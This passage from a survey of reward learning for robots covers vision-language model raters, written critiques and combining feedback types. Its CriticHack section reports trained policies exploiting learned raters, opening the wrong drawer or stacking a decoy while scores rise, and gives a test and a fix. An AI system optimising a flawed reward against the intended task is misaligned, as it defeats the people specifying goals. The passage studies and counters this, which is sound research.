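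Researchers' rubrics also focus on task completion. In Luu and colleagues' household tasks, "bad" means not completed, "average" partly completed and "good" completed. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels, from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement satisfied). A 4 means that the robot missed one minor requirement, and a 3 that it made good progress but violated a major one. These ratings are closer to the progress scores that Yu, Fang and colleagues collected than to judgments of how the robot moved.

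### Asking a general model for ratings

Luu and colleagues' method, ERL-VLM, first prompts Gemini 1.5 Pro to analyse what the images show about the task, then prompts it for a rating based on that analysis. For the simulated arm, the model receives one image, with the arm removed so that the analysis focuses on the object. For tasks in a simulated kitchen, it receives a sequence of images and the actions between them.

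The ratings train a reward model through White and colleagues' class boundaries, with two changes. The algorithm sets the boundaries separately for each training batch, which fails if every segment in the batch is rated bad. ERL-VLM therefore puts examples of every class in each batch and gives rare classes more weight. It also replaces the cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error, because the model's ratings contain mistakes:

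$$L = \sum_i |\mu_\sigma(i) - Q_\sigma(i)| = 2\,(1 - Q_\sigma(y))$$

Here $y$ is the class that the vision-language model chose, and $Q_\sigma(y)$ is the reward model's probability for that class. When this probability is 0.01, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6, and it keeps growing as the probability falls. The new loss is 1.98 at the same probability and never exceeds 2, so a few absurd ratings can't dominate training. The drawback is that a correct rating also has little effect on training if it contradicts the current reward model.

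This loss improved results more than any other change Luu and colleagues tested, but the usual explanation may not apply. Their published formula omits White and colleagues' parameter $k$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. With three classes, every class then gets a probability of at least about 0.15, so cross-entropy couldn't produce very large losses either.

ERL-VLM's rewards worked better than those from other vision-language methods on six of seven kinds of task. One of those methods, RL-VLM-F, uses the same model to choose the better of two images. It did about as well as ERL-VLM at opening a drawer but learned almost nothing in the kitchen. Luu and colleagues argue that a comparison needs twice as much input, and that a model comparing two equally bad attempts often reports a difference that isn't there. However, each rating query in the kitchen requested a separate rating for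 every step in the clip, while each comparison query requested one answer, so 1,500 queries didn't give the two methods equal amounts of feedback.

Gemini also rated 50 recorded demonstrations for each of three tasks on a real robot arm. A policy trained on the resulting reward opened a drawer 60% of the time, compared with 37% for a reward given only at the end of each demonstration and 23% for plain imitation. In simulation, four rating classes did worse than two or three. Two worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where the outcome is clear-cut, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be half open.

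### Training a model to score robot videos

Lee and colleagues trained a model specifically to score robots. Their main obstacle was that public collections of robot recordings contain mostly successful demonstrations, so they made failures out of successes in two ways:

1. They kept the video and changed the instruction. A robot that puts a pepper in a pot has made partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it was to clean the pot.
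2. They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot stops before finishing.

A vision-language model checked the new labels and discarded doubtful ones. The researchers added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people had scored real successes and failures. The combined set had 45,072 training examples, each with a video, an instruction and a score from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-VL, to predict the score and kept the version with the smallest average error on separate validation videos.

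On 2,831 test videos with human-verified labels, the 8-billion-parameter version was off by 0.67 levels on average, compared with 0.89 before this training. GPT-5 mini, the best of the general models tested, was off by 0.69.

The invented failures were essential to the overall result, but they don't seem to have helped with real failures. Without them, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on the whole test. On the RoboArena videos, which show real robot failures, its error was 0.80 without them and 0.81 with them. The benefit therefore came from the part of the test whose failures the researchers had invented using the same methods.

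Lee and colleagues then used the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning on a real arm. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The trained rater did much better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics, though its average error on the test videos was only about a quarter of a level smaller. A person's reward was still better than either model's.

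### Comparisons as labels for failed attempts

Real failures are hard to score moment by moment, because the robot may gain and lose progress several times. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, mostly avoid such scoring by using comparisons. They collected over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, together with videos of people. Where a collection such as RoboArena already had people's scores, they used those. They labelled other failures without asking anyone to score them:

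- A failed attempt appears next to a successful demonstration of the same task. The label says only that the demonstration is better.
- A video of a different task loses the comparison and gets a progress score of zero throughout.
- A successful video plays forwards and then partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. It loses to the ordinary version, and its progress score falls during the reversed part.

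Robometer is also a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion parameters. It takes an instruction and one or two videos, with eight frames from each. Its loss is the sum of three cross-entropy terms, for predicting which video is better, the progress at each frame and whether the task is complete. In a demonstration of $T$ frames, the progress target at frame $t$ is $t/T$.

Liang and colleagues removed parts of this training to find out what mattered. They measured how well the final scores put failed, partly successful and successful attempts in order, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one:

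| Training | Order, simulated tasks | Order, new scenes | Gap between success and failure, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress scores only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed attempts also added | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons helped even when the data contained no real failures. But they had little effect on how steadily scores rose during successful attempts in the new scenes, where the correlation between score and time was already 0.93.

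This doesn't show that comparisons work better than ratings in general. The demonstrations' progress scores were based on elapsed time, not a rater's judgment, and Liang and colleagues didn't test ratings and comparisons against each other on the same failures. The last row also adds both new videos and new comparisons, so it can't separate their effects. A fairer test of the whole method trained both models on RoboReward's data. Robometer then scored 0.55 for order in the new scenes and RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.50, a much smaller difference than when Robometer was trained on its own data and scored 0.64.

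The effect on a real robot was larger. Reinforcement learning with Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% on a simple task, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

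Comparisons can also train a model to score change over time. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), a general model chooses between two images at a time, and its choices train one reward model for the current state and another for progress since an earlier moment. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a critic on pairs from a policy's own successes and failures. They used it to choose among possible actions by comparing predicted videos of their results, which raised success on real tasks by 11% without retraining the policy.

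### Describing before scoring

General models have improved since Lee and colleagues' tests, but they are still biased towards reporting success. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and told it the task was to unfold the shirt. The model wrote a program that rewarded any change between consecutive frames, so the robot would have earned a reward just for moving.

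The method separates describing from scoring. The model first lists the objects in the scene. In a second call, which omits the instruction, it describes what the robot does to them. In a third call, it receives the description and the instruction, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment against that criterion.

The parts work best together. With a smaller Gemini model, direct scoring reached 0.49 on Liang and colleagues' ordering test. Writing a success criterion raised this to 0.56, but hiding the instruction with no other change lowered it to 0.34. Descriptions written without the instruction can leave out objects that matter, so the method needs the list. The full method reached 0.63 with the smaller model and 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with the 0.64 that Liang and colleagues report for Robometer. A general model with a good prompt can now match or beat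 models trained on robot data.

Memmel and colleagues also used these scores to train a real arm to put fruit in a bowl. At first, the arm kept picking up a toy ice cream cone instead and succeeded only 10% of the time. The method gave no reward for picking up the cone, and the success rate reached 100% after about 90 minutes. The success rate was 5% with TOPReward, which uses the probability a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether the robot did the task.

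### When a policy exploits the rater

A rater can do well on a fixed set of videos and still be a bad reward, because training makes the robot produce more of whatever scores well. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that this can happen while the success rate is rising.

In their main test, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a wrong-object failure whenever the arm pulled the upper drawer further out and didn't complete the task. Before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and made this mistake 14.1% of the time. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over three to five training runs per reward:

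| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate alone would suggest that all four rewards had worked. The problem also appeared on a real arm, where the researchers ran the simulation-trained policies in 120 trials per reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with true completion.

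Failed attempts often received high scores. Robometer's published recipe ends an attempt and counts it as a success once the model's predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the prediction exceeded this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of real successes.

The usual accuracy test does not reveal this. Given one success and one failure from the original policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but when the failure involved the wrong object, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure is high because only about one failure in six was of this kind, and in most of the others the arm made little progress, which Robometer detected easily.

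Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalises moving too far from the original policy. The best policy under such a penalty produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$P_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto P_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{\eta\, r(\tau)}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the rater's score and $\eta$ is the strength of the optimisation. When $\eta$ is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. It doesn't need to score higher than success.

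On the drawer task, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 across all attempts. This implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt got the average score for its kind, optimisation with $\eta = 2$ would raise successes to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures to 23%. After training with Robometer, the measured rates were 27% and 25%. Both rose as attempts in which the arm achieved very little became less common.

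This also shows the limit of ERL-VLM's robust loss. Scattered mistakes partly cancel across many ratings, but if a rater consistently gives high ratings for opening the wrong drawer, the robot learns to open that drawer.

#### Predicting and repairing the problem

The formula suggests a test that an engineer can run before training:

1. Run the original policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
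3. Score every attempt with the rater.
4. Reject the rater if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The original policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target. Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer would increase decoy stacking in one of three arrangements. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and seven were made before training. The test still requires someone to label the attempts and know which mistakes to look for.

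The fix changes the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, the system puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new ones. An arm that opened only the upper drawer then appears to have done nothing. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. In the troublesome stacking arrangement, success rose from 19% to 82% and no decoy stacks remained. On the real arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

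Simpler repairs didn't work. Training more gently only made the mistakes grow more slowly. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved didn't work on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. Subtracting the score for the instruction "open the upper drawer" didn't help either, because Robometer gave nearly the same scores for both instructions.

Re-rendering needs a simulator and addresses only one kind of mistake. It wouldn't help with a spoon that passes too close to a pan, because the pan never moves. Luo and colleagues tested Robometer, RoboReward-8B and, in a restricted version of the experiment, an older image-and-text model called LIV. They didn't test a rater that describes the video before scoring it, so it isn't clear whether Memmel and colleagues' success with the ice cream cone would extend to the drawers.

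### Written critiques from a model

A model can also describe what the robot did wrong. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboThink*, trained policies to act on such critiques. They added a hidden error to every movement of a simulated arm, for example one that kept pulling its hand to the left. Claude Opus 5.5 received recent images and a table of intended and actual movements, and wrote a correction such as "push right, slightly".

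During training, the robot corrected its plan by subtracting the error Claude had estimated, then carried it out. The policy learned to produce the corrected plan when given the remark. About half of the examples instead paired a remark about a different error with a matching correction, so that the policy couldn't learn to ignore the words. Success rose from 9% to 87% when every attempt had the same error, and from 42% to 84% when the error varied between attempts.

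The method needed both the remarks and the training. In a smaller test, policies trained on the corrected plans without the remarks succeeded 0% and 22% of the time under the two kinds of error, while the full method reached 82% and 80% with the same recordings. Adding remarks to the prompt of an untrained policy lowered its success from 42% to 16% with varying errors. But each remark essentially stated a direction and a size, and subtracting Claude's numerical estimate directly from the movements gave 84% and 93% success. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to use a correction, but it didn't include a policy that received only a score.

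Memmel and colleagues compared written critiques with simple success-or-failure verdicts, using a language model that wrote programs to control a simulated robot. The model succeeded in 40.6% of cases when it was given its earlier programs and whether each had worked. Adding written critiques raised this to 51.4%. The researchers didn't retrain the model, so the critiques affected only its next attempts at the same task.

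Some of that gain may have come from general advice rather than from diagnosing the particular failure. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested this on 252 failed robot programs, with up to five more attempts at each:

| Help given before each new attempt | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Advice matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different kind of failure | 86.1% |
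| The same advice every time | 86.1% |

Advice such as "grasp the object before lifting" helped whether or not that had been the problem. In an earlier test, critiques that the model wrote about its own failures led to only 56.0% recovery, worse than simply trying again. The model had only 7 billion parameters and received no images, so a current vision-language model might diagnose failures much better. Memmel and colleagues' test would need the same control, with critiques taken from other attempts, to show that the diagnosis mattered.

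*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reports a case in which a critique probably helped. GPT-6 Astra, controlling a simulated hand, had failed to water a plant. The researchers gave it two new attempts from the same starting point and told it both times that it had failed before. In one attempt, they also gave it a critique explaining that the nozzle had been facing away from the plant. It succeeded with the critique and failed without it, but a single pair of attempts could easily differ by chance.

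More direct evidence about training comes from language models that solve reasoning problems. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), training on written critiques worked better than training on the same kind of feedback reduced to "correct" or "incorrect". None of these robot experiments makes that comparison, which would require training one policy on a model's critiques and another on the same model's scores.

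## Combining ratings, critiques and comparisons in one reward

Someone teaching a robot at home will probably give more than one kind of feedback. They might compare two trajectories, rate a third and critique a fourth, and the robot has to fit one reward function to all of it. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating every kind of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, made by a person who tends to pick options that lead to higher returns.

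### Every answer as a choice

To interpret an answer this way, a designer has to specify a choice set and a grounding function. The choice set contains everything the person could have answered. The grounding function maps each option to a trajectory, or to several possible trajectories, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a button press. The probability of answer $c$ from choice set $\mathcal{C}$ is then

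$$P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar{R}(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta \bar{R}(c')}}$$

where $\bar{R}(c)$ is the average return of the trajectories that the option maps to. With two trajectories as the options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The method also works for less obvious answers, such as whether a person presses an off switch. Pressing the switch maps to the robot's movements so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone maps to the trajectory the robot would have completed. If someone presses the switch as the spoon approaches the pan, the robot can infer that standing still was probably worth more than carrying on.

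The same method covers comparisons, segment critiques and comparative remarks:

| Answer | Choice set | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| "C is better than A" | C and A | The trajectory itself |
| "This was the best part" | Every segment of a given length | The segment itself |
| "Move farther from the pan" | Every remark the person might have made | The trajectory, changed as the remark describes |

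Jeon and colleagues included choosing the best segment only as a hypothetical kind of feedback. A designer could let people pick the worst segment instead by reversing the sign of the returns. Labelling a given segment good or bad needs a different set of options. Jeon and colleagues map praise to what the robot did and blame to what the person expected it to do. Under the same mapping, labelling a segment "bad" means that the person expected something better.

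The last row of the table follows Yang and colleagues, whose explicit and implicit losses both have this form. Jeon and colleagues ground language differently, by mapping an instruction to all the trajectories that comply with it. The difference can matter a lot. Suppose the robot can follow only trajectories A to D, the person has just watched A, and the only possible remarks are "farther from the pan" and "faster". The person's weights are 3 for clearance and 1 for speed. B, C and D are all farther from the pan than A, and their average return is 2.7. Only D is faster, and its return is 3.6. Under Jeon and colleagues' grounding, this person would say "farther" only 29% of the time, and a person with the weights reversed would say it 25% of the time. Hearing "farther" would therefore raise the robot's belief in (3, 1) only from 0.50 to 0.54. Under the earlier speaker model, in which people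 mention the change that would help most, the same remark raises it to 0.60.

The choice set is also partly a guess, because the robot can't observe which remarks the person considered. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still complies, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The robot can infer this only if its choice set includes an instruction to stand still.

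Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential formula by imagining a person who settles for a good enough option. If a designer knows only how much return this person loses on average by choosing imperfectly, many sets of choice probabilities fit that average loss. The exponential ones have the highest entropy, so they add no further assumptions. A larger average loss means a smaller β. When the person chooses between C and A, whose returns differ by 1.6, β = 1 means an average loss of 0.27.

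### Multiplying the evidence

If the answers are independent once the reward function is fixed, the robot can multiply their probabilities:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid R, \mathcal{C}_i, \beta_i)$$

Each kind of feedback keeps its own choice set and its own β, so the robot doesn't have to convert critiques into ratings or ratings into comparisons.

In the earlier example, the robot initially considers weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3) equally likely. The person prefers C to E, which favours (3, 1) by odds of 3.32 to 1. They then say that clearance most needs improving in F, which favours (3, 1) by 2.23 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 7.39 to 1, so the robot's belief in (3, 1) rises to 0.88, higher than after either answer alone.

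The independence assumption is doubtful when someone rates a clip and then explains the rating. If they misjudged how close the spoon came to the pan, the rating and the explanation will both be wrong for the same reason, but the robot will treat them as two independent pieces of evidence.

Jeon and colleagues point out another problem, which is that the kind of response a person chooses to give is itself evidence about the reward. They tested this in a grid world with lava, where a simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch the robot off. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava, so switching off was the best response. A robot that took into account that the person could have corrected it instead became more confident that lava was bad, and its later plans were better. But when the simulated person chose the kind of response at random, treating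 it as a deliberate choice made the robot's plans worse. Real people might also choose for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as typing a remark instead of giving a rating because the keyboard is closer.

### Why a rating fits less neatly

The choice set for a rating is clearly the classes on the scale, but how to ground a rating in trajectories is not obvious. Metz and colleagues map every possible rating of a trajectory to the trajectory itself. All the options then have the same return, so the choice formula would make every rating equally likely. Metz and colleagues instead require the return to equal the rating, which brings back the assumption that the classes are equally spaced.

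Jeon and colleagues' treatment of praise and blame offers a better solution when there are two classes. If $\psi$ is the return the person expected, then

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(R(\xi) - \psi)}}$$

This is a comparison with a trajectory that the robot never sees, so the robot must estimate the threshold $\psi$ as well as the reward function. A scale with $n$ classes needs $n - 1$ thresholds, like the cutpoints Baur and colleagues use, and the thresholds differ from person to person.

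Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, fixes the threshold at zero instead of estimating it. The probability of a label $c$, which is +1 for good and −1 for bad, is proportional to $e^{c\beta R}$. This is equivalent to setting $\psi$ to zero and doubling $\beta$. It works if unacceptable trajectories have negative returns, but in the spoon example even A and B have positive returns.

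Suppose the robot's belief in (3, 1) has reached 0.88, and a strict person who expects a return of 3.3 calls C bad. C has a return of 3.0 under (3, 1) and 1.8 under (1, 3), so the label is evidence against (3, 1) at any threshold. With the correct threshold of 3.3 and β = 1, the belief falls only to 0.84. With a threshold of zero, it falls to 0.71. If β is also doubled, it falls to 0.41, and the robot favours the wrong weights after a single strict rating.

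### How much to trust each kind of answer

Multiplying probabilities also requires the right β for each kind of answer. Suppose remarks really have β = 1, but the robot uses another value. This table gives its belief in (3, 1) after the person has preferred C to E and then commented on F:

| β the robot uses for remarks | Belief after "clearance" | Belief after "speed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
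| 1 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.23 |

If the robot trusts remarks three times too much, its confidence in the weights (3, 1) reaches 0.97 instead of 0.88 on the same evidence. That does no harm if those weights are correct. But a person with those weights says "speed" 31% of the time, and when that happens, the overconfident robot switches to the wrong weights. If the robot trusts remarks three times too little, it learns more slowly from a helpful remark, but an unhelpful one does less damage.

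Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated grid worlds. They studied demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. To estimate β for each, they gave the simulated person a known reward function, collected answers, and chose the β that made those answers most probable:

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\max_{\beta} \sum_i \log P(c_i \mid R_{\text{known}}, \mathcal{C}_i, \beta)$$

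For example, if a person picks the better of two trajectories 90% of the time when the gap in return is 1.2, the estimate of β is $\ln 9 / 1.2$, or 1.83. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from five answers for each of four known reward functions. The robot then got five answers about an unknown reward function. When the simulated person made many mistakes, the estimated β led to much better plans than the common default of 1, with results close to those from the true β.

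They also prove that a mistake by the person counts more heavily against the true reward function as the assumed β rises. If someone with weights of (3, 1) picks E over C, the true weights give that answer a probability of 0.23 with β = 1 and 0.03 with β = 3. Another proposition is that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function always fits the answers at least as well as any other, whatever β the robot assumes. This is less convincing because the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. For example, a perfect person with weights of (3, 1) would pick C over E, but weights of (4, 0) make that answer more probable than the true weights do at every positive β. The simulations are better evidence that it is safer to guess β too low than too high.

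A single β can partly make up for biases that don't fit the choice formula. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who paid too much attention to intense moments, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Estimating β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism or pessimism. The best β for an optimistic person varied between reward functions, so an estimate from the known rewards didn't transfer well.

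The researchers then tested the idea with seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each reward function, they estimated β from the other four. Using the estimated β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose between comparisons and demonstrations, because it steered the robot away from the unreliable demonstrations.

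This method requires people to answer as though they had someone else's preferences, which may be harder for "how human-like was that?" than for navigating a grid. As an alternative, Ghosal and colleagues suggest estimating β together with an unknown reward function. But doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so without a fixed scale for the reward, we can learn only how reliable one kind of answer is relative to another. That would be enough to stop the robot from giving remarks three times too much weight. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test ratings, segment critiques or remarks, so they provide no β values for these.

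### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues made the broadest comparison of feedback types, simulating six of them in ten environments. Six environments had simulated robots that walk, run, hop or swim, three involved driving, and one had a robot arm sweep an object into a hole. The researchers generated all the feedback from the true reward functions and from policies trained on them, rather than collecting it from people.

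For each environment, they collected 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps from policies at different stages of training, so the data included both clumsy and skilled behaviour. They then trained a separate reward model on each type of feedback:

| Feedback | How the researchers simulated it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted returns into ten bins of equal width | Squared error |
| Comparison | Picked the segment with the higher return | Cross-entropy |
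| Demonstration | Ran an expert policy and preferred the result to random behaviour | Cross-entropy |
| Correction | Preferred an expert's attempt from the same starting state | Cross-entropy |
| Description | Gave the average reward for a cluster of similar states and actions | Squared error |
| Descriptive preference | Picked the cluster with the higher average reward | Cross-entropy |

Each description is a number, not text, for a small region of states and actions, as if a person could say exactly how good it is to have the robot's leg in a certain position while pushing at a certain speed. Each dataset had 10,000 of these numbers.

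Other types of feedback matched or outperformed comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually did best, though demonstrations did best on Swimmer. In three environments, some types of feedback produced policies as good as the experts trained on the true reward. On Swimmer and Ant, all the types fell well short of the experts.

The success of descriptions is not very surprising, because they avoid the credit assignment problem. A rating gives one number for up to 50 steps, whereas a description gives the approximate reward for a single step. Descriptions are therefore the closest thing in the study to a very detailed segment critique, but people couldn't provide thousands of accurate numbers for individual steps. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect.

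Metz and colleagues also tested how well each type of feedback coped with errors. They added random noise to the ratings, and reversed comparisons when noise in the returns changed which segment had the higher return. As the noise increased, the learned rewards became less similar to the true ones, more so with ratings and comparisons than with descriptions. The noise mostly reversed comparisons between similar segments, which they note may underestimate real errors, such as misclicks. The noise was also independent between answers, so the test didn't cover what happens when someone's standards drift.

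A little noise sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect that it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to pairs whose members were almost equally good. They also found, as Kharyal and colleagues did on Cheetah-run, that a learned reward's similarity to the true reward did not reliably predict how good the resulting policy would be. Rewards that correlated weakly with the true one produced policies nearly as good as the expert on Humanoid, while highly correlated rewards produced worse policies on Ant.

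#### Averaging the reward models

Metz and colleagues combined the six types by averaging the predictions of the six reward models. Another version gave less weight to models whose predictions were more uncertain. On HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single type and did much better than the average performance of the six. On Walker2d, it did no better than that average, and sometimes worse.

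Averaging is much cruder than multiplying probabilities. Suppose a reward model trained on many comparisons learned the correct weights, (3, 1), while one trained on a few careless ratings learned (1, 3). Their average is (2, 2), which makes C and E equally good, although the person prefers C by 1.2. If the robot had fitted one reward function to all the answers, the many comparisons would have outweighed the few ratings. The uncertainty weighting is meant to have a similar effect, but Metz and colleagues warn that its uncertainty estimates may be inaccurate.

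In an earlier experiment on HalfCheetah, leaving out a bad type of feedback mattered more than including many types. The researchers put the models' predictions on the same scale and then averaged them. Every pair of feedback types that excluded corrections outperformed each of its two types alone. Adding corrections, the worst type in that experiment, removed much of the benefit. A designer without the true reward would find it harder to tell which type to leave out.

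### Training one network on everything

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trained one reward function on several kinds of feedback, without giving the robot a list of features. They turned every answer into comparisons:

1. A demonstration should have a higher return than slightly distorted copies of itself.
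2. A physical correction should have a higher return than the movement it replaced and than distorted copies of the correction.
3. A trajectory that the person ranks higher should have a higher return than one they rank lower.

Each kind of feedback has its own cross-entropy loss, and training minimises their sum:

$$L = L_{\text{demonstrations}} + L_{\text{corrections}} + L_{\text{preferences}}$$

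When training a neural network, adding the losses from each type of feedback corresponds to multiplying their probabilities, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Mehta and Losey train three networks on the same data and average their rewards. When the networks disagree about which of two trajectories is better, the robot can ask the person. The robot then plans by optimising the trajectory directly, since trial-and-error learning could be slow or dangerous with a person's hands on the arm.

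The designer chooses how many distorted copies of each demonstration or correction to generate, and more copies give that kind of feedback more weight. The method doesn't estimate β. A hundred copies of one demonstration would produce a hundred comparisons, but they would all depend on that one demonstration. Mehta and Losey gave the three kinds of feedback equal weight.

Mehta and Losey first had 15 simulated people teach a robot arm to carry coffee, either close to a table or around a laptop. Every version of the method got six pieces of feedback. Two of each kind worked significantly better than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. This is good evidence for mixing, since the total was the same. However, the robot received demonstrations all at once, while it updated its plan between corrections. They think this explains why corrections did well on their own, and it probably helped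 the mixture too.

Fifteen real people then taught the arm one of three tasks, such as scooping with a cup and pouring. Each person used the new method and three others, giving six pieces of feedback with each. The new method had the lowest average regret, meaning the return lost compared with the ideal trajectory. The difference was significant against all three alternatives on one task and against two on the other tasks. Participants also thought the new method learned better but didn't find it significantly easier to use.

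The study doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing types of feedback, because the alternatives used different learning algorithms as well as different feedback. Two of them learned from demonstrations alone and needed more data than six demonstrations provided. A better test would have been to have the same people use a version of the new method with only one type of feedback.

In further simulations, Mehta and Losey compared their network with methods that assume a fixed list of features. Those methods did as well or better when the list was complete. When it lacked a feature that the person cared about, the network usually did better, because the other methods had to fit every answer using the features they had. Combining several kinds of answers doesn't solve this problem. A robot with no feature for how level the spoon is will misinterpret a complaint about tilting, whether the person expresses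 it with a rating, a mark or a push.

### Choosing what kind of question to ask

A robot that can interpret several kinds of answers can also choose which kind to ask for. Jeon and colleagues propose asking for the kind expected to give the most information about the reward function, the same measure used earlier to choose trajectories. In a simulated test with demonstrations and comparisons, demonstrations were best at the beginning and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. Using both produced better plans than demonstrations alone, and took fewer questions to reach them than comparisons alone.

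Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on how reliable people are. When β is high, a demonstration carries more information than a comparison because the person picks from every possible trajectory. When β is low, comparisons carry more, even if β is the same for both kinds of feedback. A careless demonstration could be almost any trajectory, whereas the robot can choose two trajectories that make even a careless comparison useful.

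INQUIRE, a method by Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, chooses among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and good-or-bad ratings. Before each question, the robot works out the most informative question of each kind. It then picks the kind with the highest score,

$$\frac{I_i}{\log \lambda_i}$$

where $I_i$ is the expected information and $\lambda_i$ is the cost to the person. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a rating.

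The logarithm is an odd choice. A comparison costs twice as much as a rating, but it needs only 1.43 times as much information to get the same score. The result also depends on the units of cost. If the designer divided all the costs by five, a rating would cost 1, its logarithm would be zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid this.

The researchers tested INQUIRE in four simulated domains, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. When query costs were ignored, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. In a domain with no demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. When query costs were included, it asked for many more ratings.

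On average across the domains, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards than methods that asked only one kind of question or asked different kinds in a fixed order. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation. Demonstrations after the first then added little because the simulated teacher would repeat roughly the same motion, so a fixed order that began with three demonstrations wasted two of them.

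But the simulated teacher never made mistakes, and the robot used β = 20 for every kind of answer. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that such a robot could easily choose the wrong kind of question when learning from real people. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend that future work use a separate β for each kind of answer. They also note that a mistaken good-or-bad rating can convey the opposite of what the person meant.

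INQUIRE may also undervalue ratings because it treats "good" as choosing that trajectory over all the others the robot has sampled, whereas the simulated teacher said "good" whenever the return reached a threshold. With the four spoon trajectories and β = 1, INQUIRE's choice formula would give C only a 31% chance of being called good, and that chance would shrink as the robot sampled more trajectories. A person satisfied with any return above 2.4 would call C good much more often.

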